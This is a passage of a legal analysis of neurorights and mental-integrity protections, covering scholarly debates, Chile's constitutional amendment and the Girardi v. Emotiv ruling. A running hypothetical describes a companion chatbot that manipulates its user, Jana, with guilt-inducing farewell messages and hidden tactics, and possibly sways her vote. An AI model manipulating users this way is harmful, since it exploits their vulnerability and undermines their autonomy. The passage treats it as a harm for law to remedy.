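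Asking for a new right need not weaken the argument that existing law already covers the harm. The GDPR's right to erasure, for example, strengthened *Google Spain*. Lawmakers can also state in the new text that they are confirming and clarifying an existing right. The danger is greatest when a campaign for a new right fails, because opponents can then say that lawmakers considered the protection and refused it.

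Kettemann and Böck (2024), in *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, make the firmest case against new rights. The University of Innsbruck published their working paper with funding from the Austrian foreign ministry. They call demands for new human rights "misguided" and warn, in a version of the rights inflation argument, that new rights could complicate the law and dilute existing protection. They review life, dignity, health, expression, privacy and other rights, and find each adaptable. In response to disinformation, for example, they would rather improve media literacy and make platforms label harmful campaigns than create a right to truth online. Internet access comes closest to an exception, but in their view it too grew out of existing rights.

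Their examples show that new technology often threatens old interests, such as privacy and equal treatment. The examples are less convincing as proof that reinterpretation is enough, because much of what they recommend is new legislation. They praise the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act for combining human rights with risk assessments and transparency duties. Legislators enacted those duties, and no court could have read them into a treaty in such detail.

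Kettemann and Böck also rely on applying human rights horizontally, so that large technology companies would have to respect them as states do. But an international court that applied a treaty directly to a company would go further than the German or EU judges did in any of these cases. A state that accepted a narrow new right against manipulation would be agreeing to much less.

### Harm that nobody can point to

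Both sides of this argument assume that once a right covers a harm, someone will be able to use it. Sue Anne Teo, a researcher at Lund University in Sweden, questions that assumption in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* (2025). She criticises the "normative equivalency" view, on which rights that work offline work equally well online. Modern human rights law was a response to the atrocities of the Second World War, which had visible victims and states to blame. It still focuses on observable harm, usually to an individual. But AI can change the conditions in which people form their views without any event they could complain about.

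Teo describes three ways this happens. AI systems sort people into groups they did not choose, based on their resemblance to others. Systems built for efficiency turn disputes about justice into targets that a computer can optimise. And AI increasingly shapes what people know and the circumstances in which they act. This last process is closest to the loss of epistemic autonomy.

Teo borrows the philosopher Carol Gould's idea that freedom depends on social and material conditions, including relationships with other people, as well as on being left alone. On this view, a companion chatbot that gradually replaces someone's friends damages something human rights exist to protect, even if none of its messages would count as a violation.

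The evidence supports Teo's diagnosis for some harms more than others. An ordinary legal claim could deal with the farewell messages, because Jana has a record of them and knows which company to sue. A claim over her vote would be harder to bring, because she sees nothing wrong with how she voted. If she had consulted three chatbots and a search engine, she might not know which had influenced her.

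Human rights law has dealt with some hidden harms before. Since *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court has allowed people to challenge secret surveillance laws without proving that anyone had spied on them. The census complainants in Germany did not have to wait for officials to misuse their answers. But in those cases people were challenging a statute. If many products gradually weaken the judgment of millions of users, there may be no statute to challenge, and applicants would need to be able to challenge the absence of a law.

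Teo's objection applies equally to new rights. A right not to be manipulated is of little use to a person who has not noticed the manipulation if she must bring the claim herself. Regulators who can inspect companies' records and organisations that can sue without naming a victim would help her more, and lawmakers could create both to enforce existing rights.

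## The neurorights proposals and their critics

Some scholars think that reinterpreting existing rights will never be enough and that the mind needs rights of its own. They have argued this in most detail for neurotechnology. An electroencephalography (EEG) headset picks up the brain's electrical signals through the scalp. Implanted electrodes can ease Parkinson's disease by stimulating part of the brain, and a brain-computer interface can let a paralysed patient move a robotic arm by intending to move it. In 2017 two groups of researchers argued that such devices make new human rights necessary, and these are now known as neurorights.

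### The two founding lists

In 2017, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the law professor Roberto Andorno proposed four rights, which OpenGlobalRights' *Neurorights* sets out. One is cognitive liberty, a right to self-determination over one's own mind, which scholars had discussed since about 2000. The other three are mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste of Columbia University and several colleagues published four ethical priorities for neurotechnology and AI in *Nature*. Yuste's NeuroRights group later drew up a list of five rights, which Bublitz (2022) quotes from the group's website and criticises in *Novel Neurorights*.

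| Proposed right | Proposed by | What it would forbid | Nearest existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Ienca and Andorno | Using neurotechnology on people by force or without their consent | Freedom of thought; personal autonomy under Article 8 of the European Convention |
| Mental privacy | Both | Taking or using information from someone's mind without permission; for Yuste's group, also trading neural data outside strict rules | Private life under Article 8; data protection law |
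| Mental integrity | Ienca and Andorno | Intruding on someone's mind without permission | Article 3 of the EU Charter; psychological integrity under Article 8 |
| Psychological continuity | Ienca and Andorno | Using neurotechnology to change who someone is without their consent | Identity under Article 8; the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention |
| Personal identity | Yuste's group | Letting technology disrupt a person's sense of self | The same |
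| Free will | Yuste's group | Hidden manipulation of decisions by neurotechnology | Freedom of thought; laws on undue influence |
| Equal access to mental augmentation | Yuste's group | Unfair distribution of devices that enhance the mind | Bans on discrimination; medicines and device law |
| Protection from algorithmic bias | Yuste's group | Biased algorithms | Bans on discrimination |

*Analysis of the existing European human rights framework* (Andorno, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, compares several of these rights with existing law. The gap between the two looks widest for identity. The European Court of Human Rights has protected identity in cases where people wanted to learn about their origins, use a family name or correct the ethnicity on an identity card. None of them complained that someone had changed their character, which is the worry when a brain stimulator alters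 a patient's preferences.

The gap for mental integrity is smaller. In *Minding rights*, Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues (2023) explain why a right to bodily integrity is not enough. Magnetic stimulation from outside the skull hardly affects the body, yet doing it to someone without consent could seriously interfere with their mind. The European Court already protects psychological integrity separately. Andorno objects that in its cases the distress came from someone's abusive behaviour, as when police ignored the harassment of a disabled man, whereas a hacked brain implant would cause the harm directly. But a judge who already protects people from distress caused by insults has little reason to exclude electrodes as a cause.

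The treaties protect inner thought as well as its manifestation, though how far they protect inner thought is unsettled. Andorno reads them too narrowly when discussing cognitive liberty, arguing that they protect only the freedom to manifest one's thoughts and that neurotechnology threatens the freedom to have them.

Supporters also disagree about whether cognitive liberty includes a right to enhance one's own mind. Bublitz argued in 2013 that it does. Andorno would limit it to a right to refuse, because a right to enhancement could oblige public health services to pay for it and would give enhanced people an unfair advantage, much as doping does in sport. He calls the equal-access right on Yuste's list utopian for similar reasons.

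### Bublitz's objections and the replies

Bublitz accepts that the mind deserves legal protection, as his earlier work on cognitive liberty suggests. But he objects to the five rights proposed by Yuste's group and to adopting neurorights as a new class of rights, and he asked the group to stop lobbying. He is also concerned about rights inflation, but his more specific objections are easier to test.

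#### Thin legal scholarship

When Bublitz wrote, Yuste's group had explained its five rights only in short statements on its website and in press interviews. He knew of no peer-reviewed work in human rights or constitutional law that clearly defined any of them except mental privacy. The group's authority came from neuroscience, and Bublitz pointed out that drafting a constitution requires different skills.

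Three months later, *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste 2022) provided the kind of analysis he had asked for. It concluded that personal identity was the least protected of the proposed rights. Genser and Herrmann are lawyers, but all three authors worked for the Neurorights Foundation, which was campaigning for those rights, so their findings need independent confirmation. The objection about legal expertise never applied as strongly to the 2017 list of four rights, since its co-author Andorno is a specialist in biomedical law.

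#### No demonstrated gap

Yuste's group argued that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights offers no protection against neurotechnology because nobody could have foreseen the technology when the UN adopted the Declaration in 1948. Bublitz agrees that nobody could have foreseen it, but replies that human rights have general wording so that they cover unforeseen cases. He thinks anyone who proposes a new right should first explain where current law falls short, and that Yuste's group did not do so.

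Events in India support him. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), Indian police have since the 2000s fitted suspects with EEG headsets and played them statements about a crime, while software looks for signs that they experienced the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled, without needing a neuroright, that forcing anyone to take a related brain-wave test violated the existing constitutional protection against self-incrimination.

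Andorno replies that courts cannot always read a text this broadly. In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), the European Court refused to derive a right to divorce from the Convention because the drafters had left it out. He adds that litigation takes years, usually settles only the case at hand and may produce different results in different courts, while legislation can give people and companies clear rules in advance. These are good reasons to legislate, but an ordinary statute would address all of them except the point about *Johnston*. That point matters only if the existing text leaves out the interest in question. It is hard to argue that the text leaves out privacy, and easier to argue that it leaves out continuity of character.

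#### Unclear content

Yuste's group wants people to have "ultimate control" over their decisions. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether anyone has such control. Sceptics argue that every decision results either from a chain of causes that began before the person was born or from chance, and nobody controls either. Bublitz thinks bringing this dispute into the law would be a mistake.

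He finds the right to personal identity just as unclear. He asks whether protecting the "sense of self" would cover refugee children who are traumatised for life by watching their parents drown. The group also worries about technology that blurs the line between a person's consciousness and digital networks, but smartphones may already do this. A right that stopped people from merging with technology when they wanted to would be closer to a duty.

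One could reply that existing rights are vague too. OpenGlobalRights notes that human rights treaties rarely define their terms and that courts have seldom explained what "thought" means. Bublitz anticipated this reply and accepts that every human right is unclear at its edges, but he thinks these two are unclear at their core.

A better reply to the critics is to redraft the proposed rights. Andorno defines cognitive liberty as control over one's own mental states, which others may not alter or condition without consent. A judge applying this definition would need evidence that someone interfered without the person's consent, but not a theory of free will. However, the definition also covers advertisers, who alter people's mental states without asking.

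Bublitz thinks the useful part of the free-will proposal is a right against manipulation. He says existing rules on undue influence may be unsystematic and have loopholes, but repeating that manipulation is wrong would not fix them. Lawyers first need a theory of what manipulation is. Keese and Leiser's factors for online influence, published three years later, are a start toward such a theory.

#### Research mixed with activism

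Legislators rarely understand a new technology well enough to judge warnings about it. Yuste's group, whose website was part of Columbia University's, warned them that neurotechnology "could challenge the very notion of what it means to be human". Bublitz thinks that scientists who give such warnings have a duty to make clear where their expertise ends, and that they should also study the side effects of what they propose. For example, strict limits on neural data could obstruct medical research, and a strong right to mental privacy could keep evidence from courts. He saw no such study, although Chile had already begun amending its constitution on the group's advice.

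This is a fair criticism of how the group campaigned, but it does not show that the rights are a bad idea. Waiting for lawyers to finish their research can also do harm. Bublitz expected neurotechnology to take another decade to cause widespread human rights concerns, but police in India had already been using brain tests on suspects for years. An unreliable brain test can do an innocent person more harm than a reliable one.

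According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, the Neurorights Foundation has since removed from its website the mission statement calling for new human rights. The foundation may have accepted the criticism or decided that national legislation was a more realistic goal.

#### What is special about the brain

Bublitz calls the idea that the brain needs separate rules "neuroexceptionalism". He asks why a brain recording should need its own legal framework when search histories, phone location records and bank data do not. EU data protection law already restricts the use of health data, and if some neural data falls outside that category, legislators could extend those restrictions to it. He also points out that neurotechnology causes only a minority of the problems that neurorights are meant to solve.

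Szoszkiewicz and Yuste reply that mental privacy raises distinct problems beyond those of traditional data protection, and Andorno calls neural data unique because it is so close to a person's inner self. A more concrete reason, given in the Council of Europe's *Report of the Rapporteurs Workshop on Human Rights and Neurotechnologies* (2026), is that the brain produces this data whether or not the person is conscious of it. People can't choose what an electrode picks up the way they choose what to type into a search engine.

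Yet people also reveal things involuntarily through their voice, eye movements and typing rhythm. The expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, which included Andorno, used a separate term for this, "cognitive biometric data", and Andorno accepts that it raises similar privacy issues. All this information is sensitive because others can use it to infer someone's state of mind, even without measuring the brain.

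### Between new rights and old ones

A paper by Ligthart and colleagues brought the opposing sides together. Its nineteen authors include Bublitz, Ienca, Andorno and Sara Goering, who co-wrote the *Nature* article with Yuste. They describe three positions, which are that new rights are necessary, that existing rights only need to be reinterpreted, and that existing law is adequate. Few scholars defend the third position in print, although Ligthart and colleagues often hear it in legal and policy discussions.

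The group deliberately did not choose between these positions, but it agreed on more than the public dispute suggests. Its members recognise three families of rights, covering mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty. They note that any of these could be enacted as an ordinary statute without adding to the list of human rights. They also warn that many people who call for neurorights want to affirm a moral value rather than obtain something a court can enforce.

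Istace's *Establishing Neurorights* (2025) compares two ways of bringing neurorights into international law. Under the New Rights Approach, states would adopt them as separate human rights, while under the Derivation Approach, courts and expert bodies would derive them from freedom of thought, privacy and mental integrity.

The choice between creating a new right and reinterpreting an old one has practical consequences, as does the choice of which old right to reinterpret. If judges derived mental privacy from the right to private life, it would be qualified, and a state could sometimes justify scanning a suspect's brain to investigate a serious crime. If they derived it from freedom of thought, it might be absolute, which would rule out such scans however serious the crime. States that drafted a separate right could decide for themselves whether to make it absolute. Bublitz accepts that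 splitting off a new right from an existing one is sometimes useful, provided there is a compelling reason.

Participants in the Council of Europe's November 2025 workshop discussed another way to divide protection of the mind between two rights. Freedom of thought would cover a wide range of interference, including manipulation and undue influence, but judges could weigh it against other interests. The ban on inhuman treatment would give absolute protection against the worst cases, such as forced brain stimulation. This would avoid banning ordinary advertising, but it would make freedom of thought much like the right to private life.

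The ethicists Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera doubt that privacy law should single out the brain. They argue that neurotechnology, at least for now, raises the same privacy concerns as genetic testing and online tracking. They borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's question of whether information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people gave it. A patient expects her neurologist, but not an advertiser, to see her brain scan, and the same is true of her blood test. They also fear that a campaign about the brain alone could weaken efforts to pass stronger privacy laws for everyone.

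Andorno now describes the dispute over whether to create new rights or reinterpret old ones as "not very relevant from a practical perspective". He still wants governments to recognise a right to mental privacy, but he recommends starting with soft law, possibly followed by a binding protocol to the biomedicine convention. He also supports an emergency court procedure for people whose minds are under threat, modelled on the habeas corpus remedy against unlawful detention. This would provide a way to enforce the rights, which both founding lists lacked.

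### Which side institutions have taken

International bodies have mostly favoured existing rights. A 2021 round table of the Council of Europe and the OECD concluded that it might be premature to develop specific neurorights.

The European Parliament commissioned a team at the University of Graz in Austria to study the Neurorights Foundation's claims. The study, *The protection of mental privacy in the area of neuroscience* by Barnard, Berger and colleagues, appeared in July 2024. According to *NeuroRights*, a journal article on the debate, it warned against rights inflation and gave priority to enforcing existing rights. Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* reports that Petra Zandonella, who co-wrote the study, told a panel that a new right to mental privacy was unnecessary because the European Convention's right to privacy is broad enough. The study represents the views of eight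 outside academics and does not bind the Parliament.

UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended in 2021 both adapting existing human rights instruments and proclaiming new rights. In November 2025, UNESCO adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which is soft law and adds no right to any treaty. The draft defined neural data as data about "the structure, activity and function of the nervous system" gathered through neurotechnology, and treated it as sensitive.

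The UN Human Rights Council stressed in a 2025 resolution "the importance of applying the existing human rights framework". It has asked its expert advisers to draft guidelines on how to do this, due in early 2027.

In a report on neurotechnology in courts, policing and prisons (A/81/351), dated 27 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that the technology "raises profound human rights challenges when applied to the administration of justice". According to Inside BCI, his main recommendations are that states ban compulsory brain-based lie detection and devices that claim to read thoughts, and exclude evidence obtained in violation of freedom of thought and opinion. He also recommends that they give neural data the highest level of legal protection and press companies to check how their products affect human rights.

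*Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes Guterres's report, which calls neural data "uniquely sensitive personal data". Guterres thus agrees with Yuste that the data is special, but he invokes rights that states already recognise. His recommendations do not bind governments and have no deadline.

In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, looks beyond individual devices. It examines the AI models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data, and considers this infrastructure "a different governance challenge" from protecting each person's data.

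*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's five recommendations. They include stronger protection under EU data protection law for neural data and inferences drawn from it, and a check of whether existing EU rules are adequate. The recommendation headed "Strong Rights protection" is a call for safeguards against disproportionate control when such data is used in important decisions, but the summary contains no mention of a new human right.

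The Council of Europe's workshop made the clearest case for relying on existing rights. Its report finds "no normative void" in the Convention and warns that new human rights, despite their symbolic value, might be counterproductive. The speakers acknowledged that it is often unclear which existing right applies to a given interference, and that the European Court acts only after an interference has occurred. They wanted governments to regulate companies urgently instead of waiting for judgments.

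This agreement among institutions is weaker evidence than it looks. The Council of Europe runs the Convention system, so it is not a neutral judge of whether the system is adequate, and none of these bodies had to decide an actual victim's case.

### A chatbot needs no brain signal

A companion chatbot can influence its user without recording or stimulating her brain, so most proposed neurorights would not cover that influence. Yuste's group defines mental privacy in terms of data from measuring neural activity. Its proposed right to free will protects people from "unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". Ienca and Andorno limit their right to psychological continuity to changes made with neurotechnology.

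The pleading messages from Jana's companion app fall outside these rights. Several of the rights would have applied if the app had come with an EEG headband that measured her loneliness, although the effect on her could have been identical.

Lawmakers could widen the definition of protected data to include "cognitive biometric data", such as a voice chatbot's analysis of whether its user sounds sad. This would probably not cover what Jana told her companion chatbot, because it learned about her loneliness from the content of her messages. A definition broad enough to cover her messages would have to cover any information from which a company can infer someone's state of mind, including the books they buy. Even a perfect data rule would solve only part of the problem, because a company can send guilt-inducing farewells to every user without knowing anything about them.

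Rights tied to the mind are more likely to cover harms from AI. Andorno's definition of cognitive liberty does not mention any technology, and neither does a right to mental integrity that protects people from psychological harm. If Yuste's group removed the word "neurotechnologies" from its right to free will, the remaining ban on hidden manipulation would match Jana's complaint almost exactly.

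The reference to technology is useful, however. Electrodes are easy to distinguish from arguments, so a ban on changing minds with electrodes would not affect advertisers, campaigners or friends. Without that reference, a new right would have the same threshold problem that has held back the right to freedom of thought, unless its drafters solved it. Ligthart and colleagues see the same difficulty in a right to mental integrity.

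Even a right with a good threshold would not cover some AI harms. Neither list includes a right that would protect a pupil who can no longer do fractions without help, or a society whose opinions grow more alike. The right to psychological continuity may not fit someone whose preferences change over a year of conversations with an AI, since she chose to keep talking, and friendships and marriages change people too.

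Jana's best claim would be under a right to cognitive liberty or mental integrity that did not mention neurotechnology, because she never agreed to the company's hidden tactics. Whether she could recover her €160 would depend on who owes the duty, which Yuste's list does not specify. If lawmakers put the right in a treaty that binds only states, it would not improve her claim against the company.

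## Chile's constitutional amendment and its first test

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and its Supreme Court was the first to rule on such protection. The claimant won against a company, which could not have been a defendant under the European Convention. But the amendment contains none of the five rights that Yuste's group campaigned for, and critics in Chile think the claimant could have won without it.

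### How five rights became two sentences

Yuste had presented his ideas at the Congreso del Futuro, a science forum in Chile. On 7 October 2020, five senators from government and opposition parties proposed a constitutional amendment based on them. One was Guido Girardi, a doctor who had been working with Yuste since 2019. The official legislative history, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), reprints their motion. The motion lists Yuste's five rights and cites a demonstration six weeks earlier in which Elon Musk's company Neuralink recorded a pig's brain activity. It also cites the German census judgment of 1983 as an example of technology turning privacy into a new right, although the German judges recognized that right without a constitutional amendment.

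The first draft of the amendment prohibited any authority or individual from using any technological mechanism to "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's physical or psychic integrity without due consent. Only a statute could limit the right. The draft imposed the duty on everyone and specified what counted as a breach. Because it was not confined to brain devices, it would have covered a manipulative chatbot, but also an upsetting television advert.

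In committee, María Teresa Muñoz, a university vice-rector, worried that the draft would allow people to consent to almost any interference. Senator Carolina Goic, one of the sponsors, asked how the right would work in practice when digital platforms were already manipulating people's decisions without their noticing. Yuste agreed that the problem went beyond neurotechnology, but thought neurotechnology was different because it gives access to the mind itself.

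In January 2021 President Sebastián Piñera proposed replacing the draft with the principle that scientific progress should serve people and respect their life and integrity. Girardi wanted something stronger, a right to "brain inviolability" under which nobody could access, record or intervene in neuronal activity unless a statute allowed it and the person consented. In April the committee merged the proposals, keeping the president's principle and turning Girardi's right into an instruction to the legislature. Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, advised against adding the word "mental", because courts might then read the amendment as covering only neurorights.

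The Senate approved the amendment by 37 votes to none in December 2020 and the new text by 39 to none in April 2021. The Chamber of Deputies later backed it by 143 to none, with one abstention. In *Neuroderechos en Chile*, Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) take these votes as a sign that nobody had debated the substance. That is a little unfair, since the committee rewrote the whole text. One senator, Francisco Huenchumilla, also pointed out that the constitution already protected psychic integrity and that courts elsewhere adapt old provisions to new times. He asked the committee to consult constitutional lawyers but voted in favour.

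Piñera signed Law 21.383 on 14 October 2021, and the official gazette published it on 25 October (Diario Oficial, *Ley N° 21.383*, 2021). Voters rejected two drafts of a new constitution in 2022 and 2023, so the amended constitution remains in force.

### What the text requires

The amendment adds a paragraph to article 19(1), which already guaranteed the right to life and to physical and psychic integrity. The paragraph has two sentences, a general clause and a brain clause.

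The general clause requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and their physical and psychic integrity. It applies equally to vaccines, chatbots and headsets. It does not define who owes the duty or what counts as a breach, and much of it repeats the guarantee already in article 19(1). Belisario and colleagues add that Law 20.120, a 2006 law on scientific research, already required biomedical research to respect fundamental rights, and they conclude that the amendment created no new human right.

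The brain clause requires the legislature to set, by statute, the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using scientific and technological developments on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Because the clause covers all technology, Chile's Congress is constitutionally required to regulate how companies use AI on people, even when no device measures their brain activity.

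"Information" in the amendment clearly means more than the raw electrical signal. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the text does not settle how far the protection extends once software has turned the signal into a score or a profile. The text also does not specify which authority is responsible or what remedy a person has.

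Neither clause seems to give an individual a claim against anyone. The sponsors dealt with this by putting the text in article 19(1), one of many rights covered by the emergency remedy in article 20 of the constitution, the *recurso de protección* (protection action). Anyone whose right an illegal or arbitrary act has taken away, disturbed or threatened can ask a court of appeals for the measures needed to protect it. The action works against private parties as well as the state, so these rights have direct horizontal effect in Chile. Psychic integrity already had this protection before 2021, so a Chilean harmed by a company did not need the amendment to get into court.

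### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi brought the first case himself after leaving the Senate. The Supreme Court's judgment (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023) sets out the facts. He had ordered an Insight, a wireless EEG headband made by the San Francisco company Emotiv, and it arrived at his home on 21 March 2022. Emotiv uses the headband's readings to derive data on gestures, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity.

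Girardi created an account and accepted the company's terms, then installed its software and accepted them again. He recorded some of his brain data, which Emotiv stored on its servers. He had chosen the free licence, so he could not export or import any of these records, or get his own copy, without paying.

He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so. He argued that the company had exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and the sale of his data. The company also kept brain data for scientific and historical research after a user closed the account. He invoked his constitutional rights to psychic integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property.

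Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented and that the risks he listed were hypothetical and common to any online service. It said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time, but had never asked to and had not answered the company's emails. It also said that it anonymised the research data, which made it statistical information outside Chile's data protection law, Law 19.628 of 1999.

When the Court of Appeals of Santiago asked the authorities about the headset, the health ministry and the Instituto de Salud Pública (ISP), the public health agency that oversees medical devices, both said that it could be sold without authorisation. The customs service said that importing the headset required a certificate and that customs could find none. The court rejected the claim on 24 May 2023. According to Bravo (2024), a specialist in administrative law, the court found that the risks were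 abstract and that Girardi had agreed to the terms.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. Its reasoning had four main steps:

1. The 2021 amendment shows the constitution's special concern with neurotechnology and is a "direct mandate of protection".
2. Law 20.120 requires prior, express, free and informed consent for scientific research on a human being. Anonymising data does not remove the need for that consent, and a customer who accepts the terms of a gadget has not tacitly given it. The consent must be specific and state the purpose of the research.
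3. Brain activity used to be private and recorded only in medical settings. When a new technology reaches it, the state must anticipate the possible effects, so the competent authority has to examine the device before anyone sells it in Chile.
4. Emotiv had sold the headset without all the necessary authorisations and without the health authority having assessed it in this light. That violated Girardi's psychic integrity and his privacy.

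The Court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the device. It told the ISP and the customs service to assess the headset and make sure that its sale and data handling complied with the law. It did not order Emotiv to change its privacy policy or suspend sales. Nor did it discuss freedom of conscience, the right Girardi had invoked that was closest to freedom of thought. Like European judges, the Court decided a case about the mind on other grounds.

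The Court's reasoning on consent is the most useful part for other technologies. A company that collects data to provide a service cannot assume that its standard terms also cover research. The finding on psychic integrity is much weaker. Nobody claimed that the headset had altered Girardi's mind or distressed him, and the Court did not explain how a missing permit damages a person's integrity. The European Court of Human Rights would have required him to show a serious effect on his private life.

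Bravo's objection concerns the court's role. Chilean regulators had treated the headset as a personal gadget, like a smartwatch that records a pulse, until the Supreme Court subjected it to the rules for biomedical research without identifying any error in the agencies' assessment. Bravo thinks the judges should have explained what the agencies got wrong, annulled their decision and asked for a new one. An emergency action is a poor way to write permanent rules for a market, because the court has no procedure for weighing the consequences and nobody outside the judiciary can review the result.

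Girardi, who brought the case, had co-sponsored the amendment he was asking the Court to apply, and he and his lawyers later wrote about their win in *Nature Biotechnology*. Belisario and colleagues call the litigation a *mise en scène* meant to lend legitimacy to a bill still before Congress. They say Girardi was not a vulnerable consumer, because he bought a sophisticated product and knowingly accepted its risks.

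Campaigners often choose their test cases, and Emotiv did hold data that its customer could not export. But the claimant in this staged case had suffered no injury and had apparently not tried the company's procedure for withdrawing consent, so the ruling gives little guidance on cases where a device has harmed someone.

### Would older law have given the same result?

Belisario and colleagues argue that the dispute belonged under data protection law. Law 19.628 already let people have their data cancelled, and article 19(4) of the constitution protected private life and personal data. In their view, the Court should have asked whether brain recordings are personal data and, if so, whether they are sensitive data. It answered neither question. Like Bublitz, they think existing rights already cover new threats, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life.

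The critics are probably right about the deletion order. The only obstacle was Emotiv's argument about anonymised research data, and the Court rejected it under Law 20.120, which was fifteen years older than the amendment. The customs certificate was also an existing requirement. But the critics go too far in suggesting that the Court relied on a future law, since its judgment cites only laws in force.

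The amendment is more likely to have mattered for the order to assess the device. Both health authorities had said no authorisation was necessary, and there was no evidence of harm. A court relying only on the old guarantee of psychic integrity would have had little reason to demand an assessment in advance. The Supreme Court's call for "special attention and care" also echoes the wording of the brain clause. But the Court of Appeals dismissed the case under the same amendment, so the text allowed this precautionary approach but did not require it.

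Stanford Law School accepts that privacy and data protection law might have supported the deletion, but notes that the amendment gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status. That status could matter in a later case, for example if Chile's Congress passed a law letting employers buy such data.

Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo (2026), in *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos*, are more enthusiastic, describing neurorights as a new category of human rights and the ruling as a historic precedent that puts the precautionary principle into practice. They are partly right, because the Court did act before any harm had occurred. But they overstate the ruling. They treat all four of the rights Girardi invoked as violated, though the Court found violations of only two, and they attribute to the Court a rule against standard-form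 contracts for neurotechnology that does not appear in the judgment.

### The headset and the bill after the ruling

The order requiring the ISP to assess the headset depended most on the amendment but achieved the least. In 2024 the ISP found that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use rather than diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the agency's ordinary remit, which is roughly what the ISP had told the Court of Appeals a year earlier. According to Stanford Law School, courts can provide a remedy after the event in particular disputes, but they do not create a regulator for products like this one.

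A general data protection law may fill part of the gap. Law 21.719, which takes effect on 1 December 2026, replaces the 1999 statute and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo explain that people can complain to the agency without a lawyer, and that it can investigate on its own initiative and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (a Chilean accounting unit), well over a million US dollars. The maximum triples for repeat offenders. The law does not depend on the amendment, and users of any app can rely on it.

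Chile has still not passed the statute that the brain clause calls for. The sponsors introduced it as bill 13.828-19, alongside the amendment. They wanted to give neural data the same status as organs, so that anyone using it would need the kind of consent required for a transplant. Yuste told the senators that companies would then have to sell brain-computer interfaces under the rules for medical devices. That requirement would have closed the gap the ISP later exposed.

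The bill passed the Senate and then stalled. Belisario and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be revived, but in April 2026, more than five years after its introduction, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was hearing presentations on it again and had scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste.

Some of the delay may be for the best. Belisario and colleagues report doctors' and scholars' objections that the bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and monitoring patients under anaesthetic. Its consent rules would also bar brain-computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent, some of whom need one to communicate at all. Treatment after a stroke or serious head injury cannot wait for explicit consent. Drafters could fix these problems with exceptions for medical care, but the problems are good evidence for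 Bublitz's complaint that the campaigners had not studied the side effects of their proposals.

Belisario and colleagues prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision and officials adjust the rules as they learn. These can be changed faster than statutes, but they depend on a regulator with authority over the product, and the headset had no such regulator.

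Chilean legislators are now considering another right. In July 2026 the Chamber approved in principle, with 128 votes in favour, a bill to regulate AI and combat deepfakes, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The bill would recognise a "right to digital integrity" and impose requirements on platforms and content creators. Commentators are also applying the older idea of neuroprotection more widely. *Neuroprotección* (Arab, 2026), a column for the Chilean outlet CIPER, links it to a case about Meta and treats it as a principle missing from the country's digital policy.

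### Countries that followed Chile

Girardi predicted that other countries would copy the amendment, as many had copied Chile's warning labels on unhealthy food. Few have amended their constitutions this way. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul adopted a similar amendment to its state constitution in December 2023, and Brazilian senators proposed a federal one the same year.

Elsewhere in Latin America, most proposals have been for ordinary statutes, which would not give the new rights constitutional rank. In Mexico, Senator Lagunes Soto Ruíz proposed a general law on neurorights and neurotechnology in July 2024 (*Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías*). In Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, a bill titled *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (2025) would protect brain activity, mental privacy, mental identity,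 cognitive liberty and neural data. It would regulate technologies that can record, decode, stimulate or alter neural signals, so it would not cover a chatbot.

Chile's influence is therefore easier to see in debates than in law. A statute may be a better model than a constitutional amendment anyway, because Chile's main problem since 2021 has been the lack of a statute.

### Jana's claim in Chile

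If Jana lived in Chile and the rest of her case were the same, she could bring a protection action against the chatbot company itself, without first spending years in other courts. *Girardi* would also help her. The Supreme Court there found a violation of psychic integrity without proof of injury, so her weeks of sleeplessness should support her claim. It also refused to treat a customer's acceptance of standard terms as consent to everything the company did later.

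The brain clause would not help, because the app measured no brain activity. The general clause applies to chatbots, but she would need to identify something illegal or arbitrary that the company had done. Emotiv had no import certificate and no consent for research. A companion app needs no certificate, and the ISP would probably take the same view of it as it did of the headset.

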